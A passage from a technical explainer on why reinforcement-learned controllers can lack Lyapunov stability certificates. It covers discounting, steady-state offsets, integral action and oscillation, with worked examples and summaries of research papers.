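| u = −0.62x (optimal for γ = 0.2) | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| u = −1.62x (optimal without discounting) | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| u = −2x (reaches zero in one step) | 0 | 5 |
| u = 0 (no control) | 2 | 5 |

Doing nothing and reaching the goal in a single step have the same cost. The optimal policy slows the state's growth but never brings it to the goal. The objective would therefore lead even a learning algorithm that solved this problem perfectly to return an unstable controller.

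Postoyan and colleagues also give a stability test, based on a matrix inequality, that does not require solving the discounted problem. In this example the test certifies only γ above 0.8090, which leaves out more than two thirds of the stabilising discount factors. The loop is also stable for γ between 1/3 and 0.8090, and V(x) = x² proves it because |x+| is smaller than |x|. The discounted value function px² also proves it, so the test misses these discount factors because it is conservative.

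The test fails to certify some values of γ for which the state converges, because it replaces the discounted value function with an upper bound, the undiscounted value function, which is 4.24x² here. At best, it certifies γ > 4.24/5.24, or about 0.81, for this system. At γ = 0.5, the true value function is 3.56x², and the loop multiplies the state by 0.72 at each step. The strict version of the condition by Gaitsgory and colleagues uses the true value function but ignores the cost of effort, so it certifies only γ above 0.75. Including that cost gives the exact threshold of 1/3. Long and colleagues lowered the matrix test's bound to 0.6229 by averaging V over two steps, but much of the range above 1/3 remains uncertified.

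### A stable plant that the optimal policy destabilises

In the scalar example the system was unstable to begin with, and the optimal policy merely failed to correct this. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example in which the system is stable until the optimal policy acts on it. The title refers to the linear-quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost. Their system is

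x₁+ = −0.97x₁ + 2u,  x₂+ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u,

with stage cost 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². With u = 0 the eigenvalues are −0.97 and 0.97, so every trajectory converges to zero, if slowly. The optimal loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable for γ from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above 0.12. Raising the discount factor can therefore destroy stability before it restores it.

For a linear system x+ = Ax + Bu with stage cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the optimal value function is V(x) = xᵀPx. The matrix P solves the Riccati equation

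P = Q + γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and the optimal action is u = Kx with K = −γ(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. (The Riccati equation and gain printed in Long and colleagues appear to lack factors of γ, although their formula for the scalar example is correct.) At γ = 0.05 these equations give approximately u = 0.133x₁ + 0.017x₂, and the largest eigenvalue of the closed loop is about 1.03.

The optimal action does harm only after two steps. From the state (0, 1), it reduces x₂ to 0.953, compared with 0.970 without control. But it also pushes x₁ from 0 to 0.034, and the next step adds almost 4 times x₁ to x₂. As a result, x₂ rises to 1.035 after two steps, compared with 0.941 without control. At γ = 0.05, costs two steps ahead have a weight of only 0.0025, so the small immediate gain outweighs the later loss.

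De Brusse and colleagues compare several conditions that use P to establish stability. The value function itself falls everywhere exactly when

Q + KᵀRK − (1 − γ)P

is positive definite. This is the condition ℓ > (1 − γ)V in matrix form, and in the example it holds only for γ from 0.97 to 1. For discount factors between 0.12 and 0.97, the optimal loop is stable but its value function is not a Lyapunov function. Here the gap really does belong to the value function, unlike in the scalar example, and it covers most of the possible range.

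Their new sufficient condition requires

γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q − (1 − γ)P

to be positive definite, and it certifies γ from 0.30 to 1. The proof does not construct a Lyapunov function. It assumes that the closed loop has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more and derives a contradiction from the Riccati equation. The result is a proof of stability, but it provides no function that a verifier could check and no sublevel sets.

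Adding a quadratic correction xᵀXx to the value function closes the remaining gap. With F = A + BK, de Brusse and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if and only if there is a symmetric matrix X such that γP + X and

Q + KᵀRK − (1 − γ)P + X − FᵀXF

are both positive definite. The corrected function xᵀ(γP + X)x is then a Lyapunov function. In the example, the condition holds for exactly the discount factors at which the loop is stable, including those below 0.02. The proof in one direction is short. Every stable linear loop has some quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀSx, and X = S − γP is the required correction.

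A stable loop always admits a positive X, because multiplying S by a large constant leaves it a valid Lyapunov matrix and eventually makes S − γP positive definite. De Brusse and colleagues nevertheless consider it essential that X may be negative in some directions, whereas earlier work added only non-negative terms. The more important difference from the test by Postoyan and colleagues is that the new condition uses the actual closed loop F, while the older matrix inequality has to hold for every pair of state and action, including actions the policy never takes.

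The theorem guarantees that a correction exists but does not make it easier to find. Computing X takes as much work as computing S directly, and for a linear loop it is quicker to check stability from the eigenvalues, as de Brusse and colleagues acknowledge. Their conditions are meant for cases where an algorithm has learned the value function and an engineer wants to use it as evidence of stability. For neural policies, Long and colleagues built their Lyapunov candidates in a corresponding way, by adding a learned correction to the learned value function.

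### What holds for nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems, the general guarantee is weaker than asymptotic stability. Postoyan and colleagues assume that the controller can bring the system to the goal at a limited cost, and that any lasting departure from the goal shows up in the stage cost. Under the second assumption, called detectability, the stage cost can still be zero at some states other than the goal. For example, the squared angle is zero whenever the rod is upright, even if the rod is moving, but a moving rod cannot stay upright.

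Under these assumptions they prove semiglobal practical stability, with the discount factor γ as the adjustable parameter. For any bounded starting region and any small neighbourhood of the goal, there is a threshold below 1, depending on both sets, such that for every larger γ the optimal policy brings all trajectories from the region into the neighbourhood and keeps them there. Once a policy has been trained with a given γ, the theorem guarantees only that trajectories reach and stay in some neighbourhood of the goal, which may be too large to be useful.

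The earlier example with stage cost x² + |u| shows why exact convergence needs further assumptions. Its optimal policy stops at a distance of (1 − γ)/(2γ) from the goal, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1. Inside that distance the policy applies no control, so V(x) = x²/(1 − γ) and the ratio of V to ℓ equals the forbidden value 1/(1 − γ). Outside it the ratio is smaller and V falls.

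*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about this pattern. If V(x) ≤ Cℓ holds only between an inner and an outer distance from the goal, with C below 1/(1 − γ), trajectories that start within a certain range end up in a neighbourhood of the goal whose size depends on the inner distance. If the inequality holds at every state, they converge to the goal itself.

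The analysis also covers stage costs that don't penalise distance from the goal at all. One example is the earlier system x+ = 2x + u with stage cost u² and the requirement that x stay between −1 and 1. Without this requirement, the optimal policy is to do nothing while the state doubles at every step. The requirement forces the policy to act, and the optimal closed loop is x+ = x/(2γ), which converges for γ above 0.5. Convergence slows as γ decreases towards 0.5, because a lower γ favours postponing effort.

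To analyse such problems, Gaitsgory and colleagues first subtract any constant cost of staying at the goal from the stage cost. They then look for a bounded function λ, zero at the goal, such that adding λ(x) − γλ(x+) to the stage cost makes it positive away from the goal, where x+ is the next state. In the discounted sum, each −γλ(x+) cancels the λ term of the next step, so only λ at the starting state remains and the optimal policy doesn't change. The existence of such a function is called discounted strict dissipativity.

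This property alone does not prove stability, as Zanon and Gros (2021), in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, point out. They add a second inequality that makes V + λ fall along the optimal trajectory. They also show that, under their assumptions, the discounted problem has the same optimal policies as an undiscounted one with stage cost

ℓ − (1 − γ)V(x+).

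Discounting thus effectively reduces the stage cost of each step, and the reduction is larger when the future cost from the next state is higher. If the reduction equals the stage cost, the step adds nothing to the total cost in the equivalent problem, even if the system has come no closer to the goal.

When random disturbances never stop, the state usually cannot settle at a point. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) therefore proves practical recurrence, meaning that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the goal. The discount factor again determines how small this neighbourhood can be.

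Most of these theorems concern optimal policies, but a trained network is at best close to optimal. Westenbroek and colleagues allow for this with an optimality gap, the difference between the policy's value function and the optimal one. Suppose the optimal value function is at most C times the state cost (the part of the stage cost that depends on the state), and the gap is at most δ times the state cost. The policy is then asymptotically stable if C + δ < 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and C = 60, the gap can be almost 40 times the current state cost, which seems a loose requirement.

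The state cost is zero at the goal, so the gap must be zero there too. A network with a small nonzero output at the goal moves the system away from it and incurs a positive cost, so no δ satisfies the condition. The 2016 theorem by Gaitsgory and colleagues for nearly optimal policies allows a constant error near the goal, but guarantees only that trajectories reach a neighbourhood of the goal whose size depends on the error. Both results require the bound to hold at every state, whereas training reduces an average over sampled states.

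### Raising the discount factor

Training with γ closer to 1 can help. For linear systems with quadratic costs, under the usual assumptions, the optimal loop is always stable once γ is close enough to 1. For nonlinear systems, raising γ shrinks the neighbourhood of the goal to which the theory can guarantee convergence. De Brusse and colleagues describe a common technique in which an algorithm starts with a small γ and increases it step by step until it is at or near 1.

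A higher discount factor makes learning harder. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) attributes the popularity of discounting partly to contraction. In each round of value iteration, a basic algorithm, the estimate of V(x) is replaced with the lowest value of ℓ + γV(x+) over all actions. This update is a contraction for γ < 1 because it multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the error takes 44 rounds for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999, and for γ = 1 the bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

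Westenbroek and colleagues note that problems with large discount factors also often need vast data sets and careful tuning, which is a serious obstacle when the data come from a physical robot. They propose keeping γ small and adding W(x+) − W(x) to each stage cost, where W is an approximate Lyapunov function that an engineer designs or an algorithm learns in simulation. An action that reduces W then immediately lowers the stage cost, so the algorithm does not have to look as far ahead to find a stabilising policy.

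Adapting controllers to real hardware with this method took little data: one 10-second trajectory for a controller that swings up a pole on a cart, and 5 minutes for a controller that walks a four-legged robot. In simulation, the new cost function produced stabilising policies with orders of magnitude less data than standard cost functions. But the method depends on a reasonable W, and it can't help with a policy that is already fixed because it changes the training objective.

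After training, a fixed policy's value function can be recomputed with a different discount factor. This changes only the weights in the sum, not the policy or the closed loop. In the example by de Brusse and colleagues, a policy trained with γ = 0.5 gives a stable loop, although its discounted value function rises at some states. The undiscounted cost of that same policy is finite and falls by ℓ at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. For a linear loop, solving the Lyapunov equation FᵀSF − S = −(Q + KᵀRK) gives this cost.

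For a neural policy, an engineer would have to estimate the undiscounted sum from long simulations, fit a function to the estimates and verify the result. The sum must also be finite. If the policy leaves the rod 0.05 radians from upright, the undiscounted cost is infinite, and the policy's value function cannot be a Lyapunov function for the upright position under any discount factor.

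## Why do trained policies come to rest beside the goal?

A Lyapunov function for the goal can exist only if the closed loop stays at the goal once it gets there, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not enforce. Long and colleagues remark that in practice trained policies often converge to a neighbourhood near the goal rather than the goal itself, so they excluded a small ball around it from their tests. Even a tiny distance between the resting point and the goal, called the steady-state offset, rules out every certificate at the goal.

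### Why no certificate exists at the goal

The closed loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)). If it moves the goal to another state, so that g(0) = c with c ≠ 0, then one step from the goal raises every candidate V from 0 to V(c) > 0. Because V and g are continuous, the change V(g(x)) − V(x) is also positive at every state close enough to the goal. The decrease condition exempts the goal but applies to these nearby states, so V violates it. The argument holds for every continuous V, so a larger candidate class does not help.

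Take the unstable system x+ = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −0.7x + 0.02. The policy's output should be zero at the goal but is 0.02. The closed loop is

x+ = 0.5x + 0.02.

From x = 1, the state moves through 0.52, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.10 and approaches 0.04, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.04. With V(x) = x², the decrease condition requires |0.5x + 0.02| < |x|, which fails for every x between about −0.013 and 0.04. Other candidates for V fail on different sets, but each set contains an interval around zero and the state 0.04, where V cannot decrease because the state doesn't move.

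The offset can be much larger than the error in the policy's output. If a loop multiplies the state by a at each step and the output error adds c, the state comes to rest at c/(1 − a). With c = 0.02, the offset is 0.04 for a = 0.5 and 2 for a = 0.99. If the policy for the pendulum from the first section applies the torque −kθ + 0.02 when the rod is still, the rod rests where this torque balances gravity. That point is 0.9 degrees from upright for k = 2 and 4.3 degrees for k = 1. At k = 1, gravity cancels almost three quarters of the restoring torque, so the rod has to lean further before the remainder balances the error.

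### Offsets that training leaves behind

A network's output at the goal depends on all its weights and biases. Training adjusts these to improve average performance over many states, so the output at the goal would be exactly right only by coincidence. A ReLU network without biases returns zero for a zero input, but many training programs first subtract a running average from each input, so the goal no longer corresponds to a zero input.

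*Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) attributes the offsets to approximate policies and finite training times. Discounting reduces the penalty for an offset, as the previous section explained, but even a cost that favours exact convergence can provide too weak a signal for an algorithm to learn it. With a quadratic cost, reducing the error by a factor of ten reduces the cost by a factor of a hundred. The slope of the cost, which determines how much a further small improvement lowers it, also falls by a factor of ten.

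In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) measured this effect on a simulated car that has to keep a set distance from the car in front. They trained policies with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, and computed the best trajectory with a numerical optimiser. Under the quadratic cost, the learned policy left an error of 0.27 metres, while the optimiser left less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Yet the total cost was 9.24 for the policy and 9.12 for the optimiser, a difference of 1.3 per cent. The offset is therefore not optimal under the quadratic cost here, but removing it would have lowered the cost very little.

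The quadratic cost barely penalises a small offset. An error of e metres adds (e/15)²/3 to the cost of each step, so resting 0.27 metres from the target for all 600 steps adds only 0.065. If the cost uses the absolute value |e|/15 instead of the square, the same offset adds 3.6, more than a sixth of the total cost of about 20. With absolute values throughout the cost, the learned policy's error fell to 2.9 millimetres, but the car's acceleration changed more abruptly. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the quadratic cost and adding a penalty on the accumulated error, which reduced the offset to between 7 and 9 millimetres without large spikes. In a second task, changing lanes, the error was 23 millimetres with the quadratic cost and 0.055 millimetres with absolute values. The paper gives one figure for each method and no spread over training runs, so the exact ratios may be partly due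 to chance.

An offset of 2.9 millimetres makes no practical difference to a driver, but it rules out a certificate at the goal just as 0.27 metres does, because the proof above works for any nonzero offset. A smaller offset only shrinks the set of states where V fails to decrease.

The training signal can also weaken when the algorithm uses a Lyapunov function instead of a value function to evaluate the policy. *Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (2020) shows that the slope of such a function is zero at the resting point. If the simulated trajectories end too close to that point, they provide almost no information about how to improve the policy.

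The state can come to rest beside the goal even when the policy's output at the goal is exactly zero. Suppose the policy for x+ = 1.2x + u is u = −20x³, which barely acts on small errors. The goal is a fixed point, but near it the state grows by almost 20 per cent per step. This growth stops at x = 0.1 or x = −0.1, where the policy's action balances it. Both points attract nearby trajectories. Because the goal is unstable, no certificate exists there either.

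### Offsets from a mismatch with the real system

An offset blocks the search for a certificate only if the model includes it. Suppose the policy is u = −0.7x, without the output error, and the model is x+ = 1.2x + u. The loop in the model is then x+ = 0.5x, and V(x) = x² is a valid certificate. If the real system has a constant load that adds 0.02 at every step, the real state settles at 0.04, as in the earlier example. The certificate is still correct for the model but does not reflect the offset in the real system.

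*Physical AI* (2026) describes such a load on a mobile robot climbing a slope, in an example that does not involve reinforcement learning. To hold a constant speed, the robot needs a constant drive force against gravity. A proportional controller, whose command is a multiple of the current error, can produce this force only while the robot is moving slower than its target speed, so the robot settles below that speed.

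In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a neural policy in simulation to hold the roll and pitch angles of a small unmanned aircraft. In flight tests in Norway in September 2021, the angles stayed consistently to one side of their targets, an error the simulator did not show in this form. Level flight needs a constant deflection of the control surfaces, and the team had calculated that deflection from a model whose pitching moment differed significantly from their measurements. This could explain an offset in flight, although they did not isolate the cause.

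The policy already received a running sum of past errors as an input, which should in principle let it correct a persistent offset. But this sum lost 1 per cent of its value at each step, so under a constant error e it levelled off at 100e. The policy could therefore settle into a constant action with the error still present. The reward also made no distinction between errors below 3 degrees. Bøhn and colleagues tried five changes:

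- a sum that loses nothing;
- a sum that loses less per step, for example 0.1 per cent;
- a separate integral term outside the network, with learned gains;
- rewards that depend on the size of the error;
- training with disturbances added to the inputs.

Some of these reduced the offset, but none removed it. One explanation they offer is that larger errors in flight pushed the network's activation functions to their limits, so that a growing sum no longer changed the output. The policy also responded weakly to the sum. Near level flight, the slope of its response was about a tenth as steep as a conventional autopilot's and had the opposite sign, although they caution that this slope does not represent the response over a wider range.

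A policy with no consistent error in the simulator may still have no certificate there, because a certificate requires an offset of exactly zero. The team varied the simulated aircraft between episodes, so the deflection needed for level flight presumably varied too. They would have to check each model separately.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, deliberately created a mismatch in simulation by training a policy on a model of one experimental run, or discharge, and testing it on a model of another. A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the controller has to keep the plasma at the right height. The target height rose by 50 millimetres, stayed there and returned within a quarter of a second. Adding an integral of the error outside the policy reduced the tracking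 error, weighted by elapsed time, from 14.14 to 3.06 (in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s²). This error includes lag while the target was moving as well as the offset. The root-mean-square voltage rose from 24.4 to 30.3.

The same test is evidence that mismatch causes the offset. A linear-quadratic regulator, which by design outputs zero at its own target, kept a large offset on the second discharge and scored 96.07, compared with 9.20 when it had integral action. An offset after transfer to another system is therefore not evidence of a defect in reinforcement learning, and a certificate for the original model could not have ruled the offset out.

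### Integral action that the policy learns

*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) names two main ways to make learned controllers more precise: changing the reward and giving the policy the integral of the error as an input. A classical integrator accumulates the measured error and adds a multiple of the sum to the action. The sum keeps changing while the error is not zero, so the system can rest only where the measured error is zero.

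Weber and colleagues let the network learn what to accumulate by giving it two outputs for each control signal. The controller adds the first output to a running sum of the second and applies the total. They tested the design in simulation on two tasks: holding the voltage of a small power grid while the load changes, and making the currents in an electric motor follow a reference. For each task they trained 550 ordinary DDPG policies and 550 with the added sum, then compared the best of each kind over 20 constant loads or references after the initial transients had died away.

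| Steady-state error of the best controller | Voltage task | Motor task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.0528 | 0.1236 |
| Policy with a learned sum | 0.0273 | 0.0473 |
| Conventional controller with an integrator | 0.0276 | 0.0002 |

The error measure fell by 48 and 62 per cent. The paper reports improvements of up to 52 per cent and of more than 38 per cent, but these figures match the share that remained. The measure averages the square root of the error, expressed as a fraction of a limit value. If the error were the same for every motor reference, the error itself would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.2 per cent of the current limit. In the voltage task, the conventional controller does no better than the learned one, probably because most of the remaining error comes from sensor noise.

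In the motor task, the learned sum leaves an offset that the conventional integrator does not. The system can rest only when the sum stops changing, which happens where the network's second output is zero. Training does not force that output to be zero exactly where the error is zero, so the system can come to rest away from the goal, as it can with an ordinary policy. The sum's benefit also varied between training runs. The median motor policy was slightly worse with the sum than without it, but the team had tuned the training settings only for the voltage task.

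### What can be done when the policy is fixed

After training, an engineer can move the certificate to the actual resting point or change the controller so that the system rests at the goal. The table shows four such remedies applied to the loop x+ = 0.5x + 0.02.

| Remedy | New loop | Resting point | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre V at the fixed point | x+ = 0.5x + 0.02 | 0.04 | Only the certificate |
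| Subtract the policy's output at the goal | x+ = 0.5x | 0 | The policy's output bias |
| Add 0.0286 to the policy's input | x+ = 0.5x | 0 | The input, but no weights |
| Add an integrator, z+ = z + x, and subtract 0.1z from the action | x+ = 0.5x + 0.02 − 0.1z | 0, with z = 0.2 | The controller gains a state, but no weights change |

Only the first remedy leaves the policy and the closed loop unchanged. The distance from 0.04 halves at each step, so V(x) = (x − 0.04)² falls by 75 per cent each time. The certificate proves convergence to 0.04, and the engineer has to decide whether that is close enough to the goal. Such a certificate can be more informative than a proof that the state reaches some neighbourhood of the goal, because it gives the exact resting point in the model.

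The engineer has to know the fixed point exactly. If V is centred a distance δ away from it, the proof that rules out certificates centred at the goal applies again, on a smaller scale. In this example V fails to decrease on an interval of length 4δ/3, so even an error of one millionth produces counterexamples. In a piecewise-affine loop, the map around the fixed point is x+ = Ax + b, and solving (I − A)x = b in exact arithmetic gives the fixed point. Otherwise the verifier can exclude a tiny neighbourhood of the fixed point, as it often does at the goal.

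Subtracting π(0) from every action, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the goal a fixed point if the goal needs no holding action. The subtraction changes the action in every state, including those where the policy worked well, so earlier test results no longer apply. It also doesn't ensure that the goal is stable. The policy u = −20x³ already outputs zero at the goal, so subtracting that output changes nothing, and the state still moves away to 0.1 or −0.1. Long and colleagues subtract the learned value function's value at the goal, which makes the function zero there but does not stop the state from moving away from the goal.

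In flight, Bøhn and colleagues estimated the offset and shifted the target angles they gave the policy, which fully compensated for the error. They note that an integrator in an outer loop could make this adjustment automatically. The shift changes the closed loop without changing the policy's weights, so a certificate has to cover the policy and the shift together.

An integrator also corrects unmeasured constant loads. In the example, the system can rest only when z stops changing, which requires x to be zero. At rest, z has the value that cancels the output error and the load. However, the integrator makes the loop less stable. With a factor of 0.1 on z, the eigenvalues have absolute value 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the original loop, and a factor above 0.5 makes the system unstable. If the actuator reaches its limit, the sum can also keep growing without affecting the system, so practical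 designs restrict it.

The certificate then has to cover the integrator's state as well, and its centre is at x = 0, z = 0.2. A pendulum with one integrator has three variables instead of two, so verification takes more computation. In a linear loop, a constant load moves the resting value of z but leaves the dynamics around it unchanged, so the same quadratic works for every load once it is re-centred. A neural policy may respond differently around each resting point, so each load may need its own proof.

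Centring V at the fixed point is therefore the only one of the four remedies that certifies the original controller. It requires a fixed point that attracts nearby trajectories. If there are two such points, as with u = −20x³, each needs its own certificate, and neither certified region can contain the goal. If the fixed point is unstable, the state may circle it indefinitely, and centring V there does not help.

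## Why do some trained policies keep oscillating around the goal?

A trained policy can keep a system close to its goal without bringing it to rest. A pendulum, for example, may sway slightly around the upright position while the motor pushes one way and then the other. If the motion repeats exactly, its states form a periodic orbit, and no Lyapunov function V exists on any set that contains the orbit. V would have to fall at every step, so it would be lower after one full cycle than at the start. This is impossible because the cycle ends at the state where it began, and V has only one value there.

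The proof does not require V to be continuous, so a larger class of candidate functions cannot help. A relaxed condition that lets V rise for a few steps, like the one Long and colleagues tested, does not help either, because from the orbit state where V is smallest, V can never drop below its current value. However, if the goal attracts the states nearest to it, a certificate may still exist on a smaller set that excludes the orbit.

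### A policy with two actions

In the system x+ = x + 0.05u, the state moves at velocity u for 0.05 seconds at each step. The policy u = −sign(x) always moves the state towards zero at full speed and stops only at exactly zero. From 0.02 the state goes to −0.03, then back to 0.02, and repeats this forever. A Lyapunov function V would need both V(−0.03) < V(0.02) and V(0.02) < V(−0.03), which is impossible.

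Shrinking the region does not help here. Every state a between 0 and 0.05 forms an orbit with a − 0.05, so orbit states lie arbitrarily close to zero. A certified set around zero would contain some of them, and therefore also their successors near −0.05.

Moving the centre of V does not help either. The loop x+ = 0.5x + 0.02 from the previous section has a certificate centred at 0.04 because the state comes to rest there. Under the sign policy, every state except zero moves by 0.05 at each step, so V cannot be centred on a resting point other than zero.

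In continuous time, the same policy brings |x| to zero at a constant rate and keeps it there. *Consistent Discretization of a Class of Predefined-Time Stable Systems* (2020) describes the oscillation as an artefact of simulating such a system with explicit time steps, and its amplitude as proportional to the step size. But a digital controller that holds each action for 0.05 seconds makes the real system oscillate too.

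*Implicit Euler numerical simulations of sliding mode systems* (2009) reproduces a two-step orbit in a system with two state variables and removes it by computing the action from the next state instead of the current one. In the example above, this rule gives u = −0.4 at x = 0.02, which takes the state exactly to zero. A policy limited to −1, 0 or 1 cannot choose that action.

Orbits can also be longer. *The Period adding and incrementing bifurcations* (2014) analyses a one-dimensional system driven by a relay, a switch with two outputs, that a digital controller updates at fixed intervals. If a constant load adds 0.01 to the state at each step of the example, the state moves down by 0.04 or up by 0.06. From 0.03 it passes through −0.01, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03 before returning to 0.03.

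### Oscillating actions and oscillating states

Chattering is rapid switching of the action between large opposite values. The Lyapunov conditions compare V at successive states, so a lasting oscillation of the state blocks a certificate, but chattering alone does not. With the policy u = −30x, the system above becomes x+ = −0.5x. The action changes sign at every step, but V(x) = x² falls by 75 per cent each time. The state can also oscillate while the action stays constant. If a frictionless system rotates its state by 5 degrees per step and the policy always outputs zero, the state returns to its starting point after 72 steps.

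If a continuous policy keeps chattering, with its action switching by a fixed amount, the state is not converging to the goal, even if the state's movement is too small to notice. If the state did converge, the action would converge to π(0), the policy's output at the goal.

Suppose the torque on the pendulum from the first section alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step. Ignoring gravity and friction, the angular velocity alternates between about 0.067 and −0.067 radians per second, but the angle swings by only 0.2 degrees. The rod would seem to stand still on a plot of the angle, although the state follows a periodic orbit.

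### Why training favours extreme actions

Control engineers call a policy bang-bang if it uses only the largest action in either direction. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used optimal control theory to explain why such policies emerge. They considered continuous-time systems in which the action a, between −1 and 1, has a proportional effect on the rate of change of the state. The optimal action at each moment maximises

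q a − c(a),

where c is the cost of the action and q measures how much a push in the positive direction improves future rewards. The result depends on c:

- if actions are free, the optimum is 1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative;
- if the cost is |a|, the optimum is zero while q lies between −1 and 1, and extreme outside that range;
- if the cost is a², the optimum is q/2, cut off at −1 and 1.

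When actions are not penalized and q is zero, this condition does not determine the action. The missing penalty therefore explains hard pushes far from the goal, but it does not make oscillation at the goal optimal. For example, in the system x+ = x + 0.05u with stage cost x², the best action near zero is −20x, which reaches the goal in one step.

The penalty for oscillating is tiny, however. With γ = 0.99, alternating forever between 0.02 and −0.03 adds a discounted cost of 0.065, while bringing the state there from 1.02 adds about 7. If the stage cost were x² + u², the same oscillation would add another 100. The reward in the standard pendulum task, given in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023), penalizes torque by only 0.001 times its square. Switching between full torques of 2 and −2 therefore adds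 a penalty of 0.004 per step, the same as a steady tilt of 3.6 degrees.

Seyde and colleagues tested how much performance depends on intermediate actions. They replaced the usual Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a continuous range, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum value for each action. They trained both versions with four algorithms on eight simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart and making animal and human figures walk or run.

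The two versions generally reached similar final scores. Exceptions included the cart-pole tasks with the SAC algorithm and a finger-spinning task with DreamerV2. Gaussian policies trained with a third algorithm, MPO, also relied heavily on extreme actions, particularly in the finger, walker and quadruped tasks.

Most of these tasks reward movement, so a policy that never comes to rest has not failed at them. Cart-pole swing-up, however, has a resting goal, and its reward includes an action penalty. The Gaussian policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to balance it. The bang-bang policy also kept the pole up, but it kept incurring the action penalty. It can never apply zero force, so the upright resting state is not a fixed point of its closed loop, and the policy cannot have a Lyapunov certificate there regardless of its score.

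Extreme actions also help an algorithm explore. Bang-bang policies covered the largest area in a task where a point moves in a plane. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare and penalised actions, the Gaussian policies learned to save effort and never found the reward, while the bang-bang policies solved the tasks. Penalising actions from the start of training can therefore prevent learning. In the ordinary walker and quadruped tasks, penalising the size and change of actions made the policies smoother but only slightly more robust to disturbances, and it lowered the quadruped's score on the original reward.

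In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) found that trained policies took extreme actions even in a noise-free, one-dimensional tracking task where the ideal action equals the tracking error. The policies behaved almost like the sign policy, which outputs only the sign of the error, and oscillated around the target. The researchers suggest that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local minimum that the algorithm does not escape.

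### Steep policies, control intervals and delays

A continuous policy can also overshoot. With u = −kx, the example becomes x+ = (1 − 0.05k)x. When k is below 20, the state approaches zero from one side. When k is between 20 and 40, the state alternates between sides but still converges. Above 40, each overshoot is larger than the last until the actuator limit stops the growth, leaving a lasting oscillation. A network whose output changes steeply near the goal acts like this controller with a large k.

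For a control interval of h seconds, the limit on the policy's slope is k < 2/h, so acting more often permits a steeper policy. Yet Mysore and colleagues found that networks seem more prone to learn non-smooth behaviour when they act much faster than the system responds. This may be because each action then has little effect, so training barely penalises a wrong one.

Delays lower the limit on k. If the policy receives the state one step late, the loop becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.05k x(t−1), which converges only for k below 20. The policy u = −30x halves the error at each step without the delay, but with the delay it produces an oscillation that grows by about 22 per cent per step. Under the sign policy, one step of delay widens the swing from 0.05 to 0.15 and lengthens the orbit from two steps to six. The certificate must then also include the delayed measurement as a state variable.

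When Seyde and colleagues added sensor delays and other disturbances after training, bang-bang and Gaussian policies lost similar amounts of reward. The researchers suggest that the robots' dynamics smooth out the jumps in the action. The similar losses support using bang-bang policies for tasks scored by reward, but they do not show that the state settles.

### High returns without convergence

Cyranka and colleagues trained a network to swing up a pole on a cart, and proved that periodic orbits exist under its control at the 0.01-second time step used in training. At every state on these orbits, at least one of the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's speed has a magnitude of 0.036 or more. The policy's return averaged 383 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of only 9, so the orbits were not apparent from the average.

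For the pendulum, Cyranka and colleagues' search found no stable periodic orbit under the deep network, but it found orbits under simple formulas used in its place. One published formula had an average return of −150 in the training simulator, close to the network's −149, and the plotted runs converged. With a different numerical rule for computing the motion and the same time step, the formula's return fell to −703, while the network's was −138. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the formula has a periodic orbit under this second rule. They also proved that orbits exist in the original simulator at shorter time steps, of 0.01 seconds or less. A certificate for one version of f therefore may not hold even for another simulation of the same pendulum.

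The state can also wander near the goal without repeating. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such behaviour by measuring Lyapunov exponents, which are different from Lyapunov functions. A tiny gap between two trajectories changes roughly in proportion to e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is the largest exponent. A positive λ in a system that stays bounded indicates chaos, in which trajectories from almost identical states soon become very different.

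They trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven Control Suite tasks, three times each, and estimated the exponents from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps. All three algorithms produced chaotic loops in the walking, running and standing tasks. In the simpler tasks, which reward staying in a fixed place, the exponents were negative for SAC and TD3 but positive for Dreamer V3.

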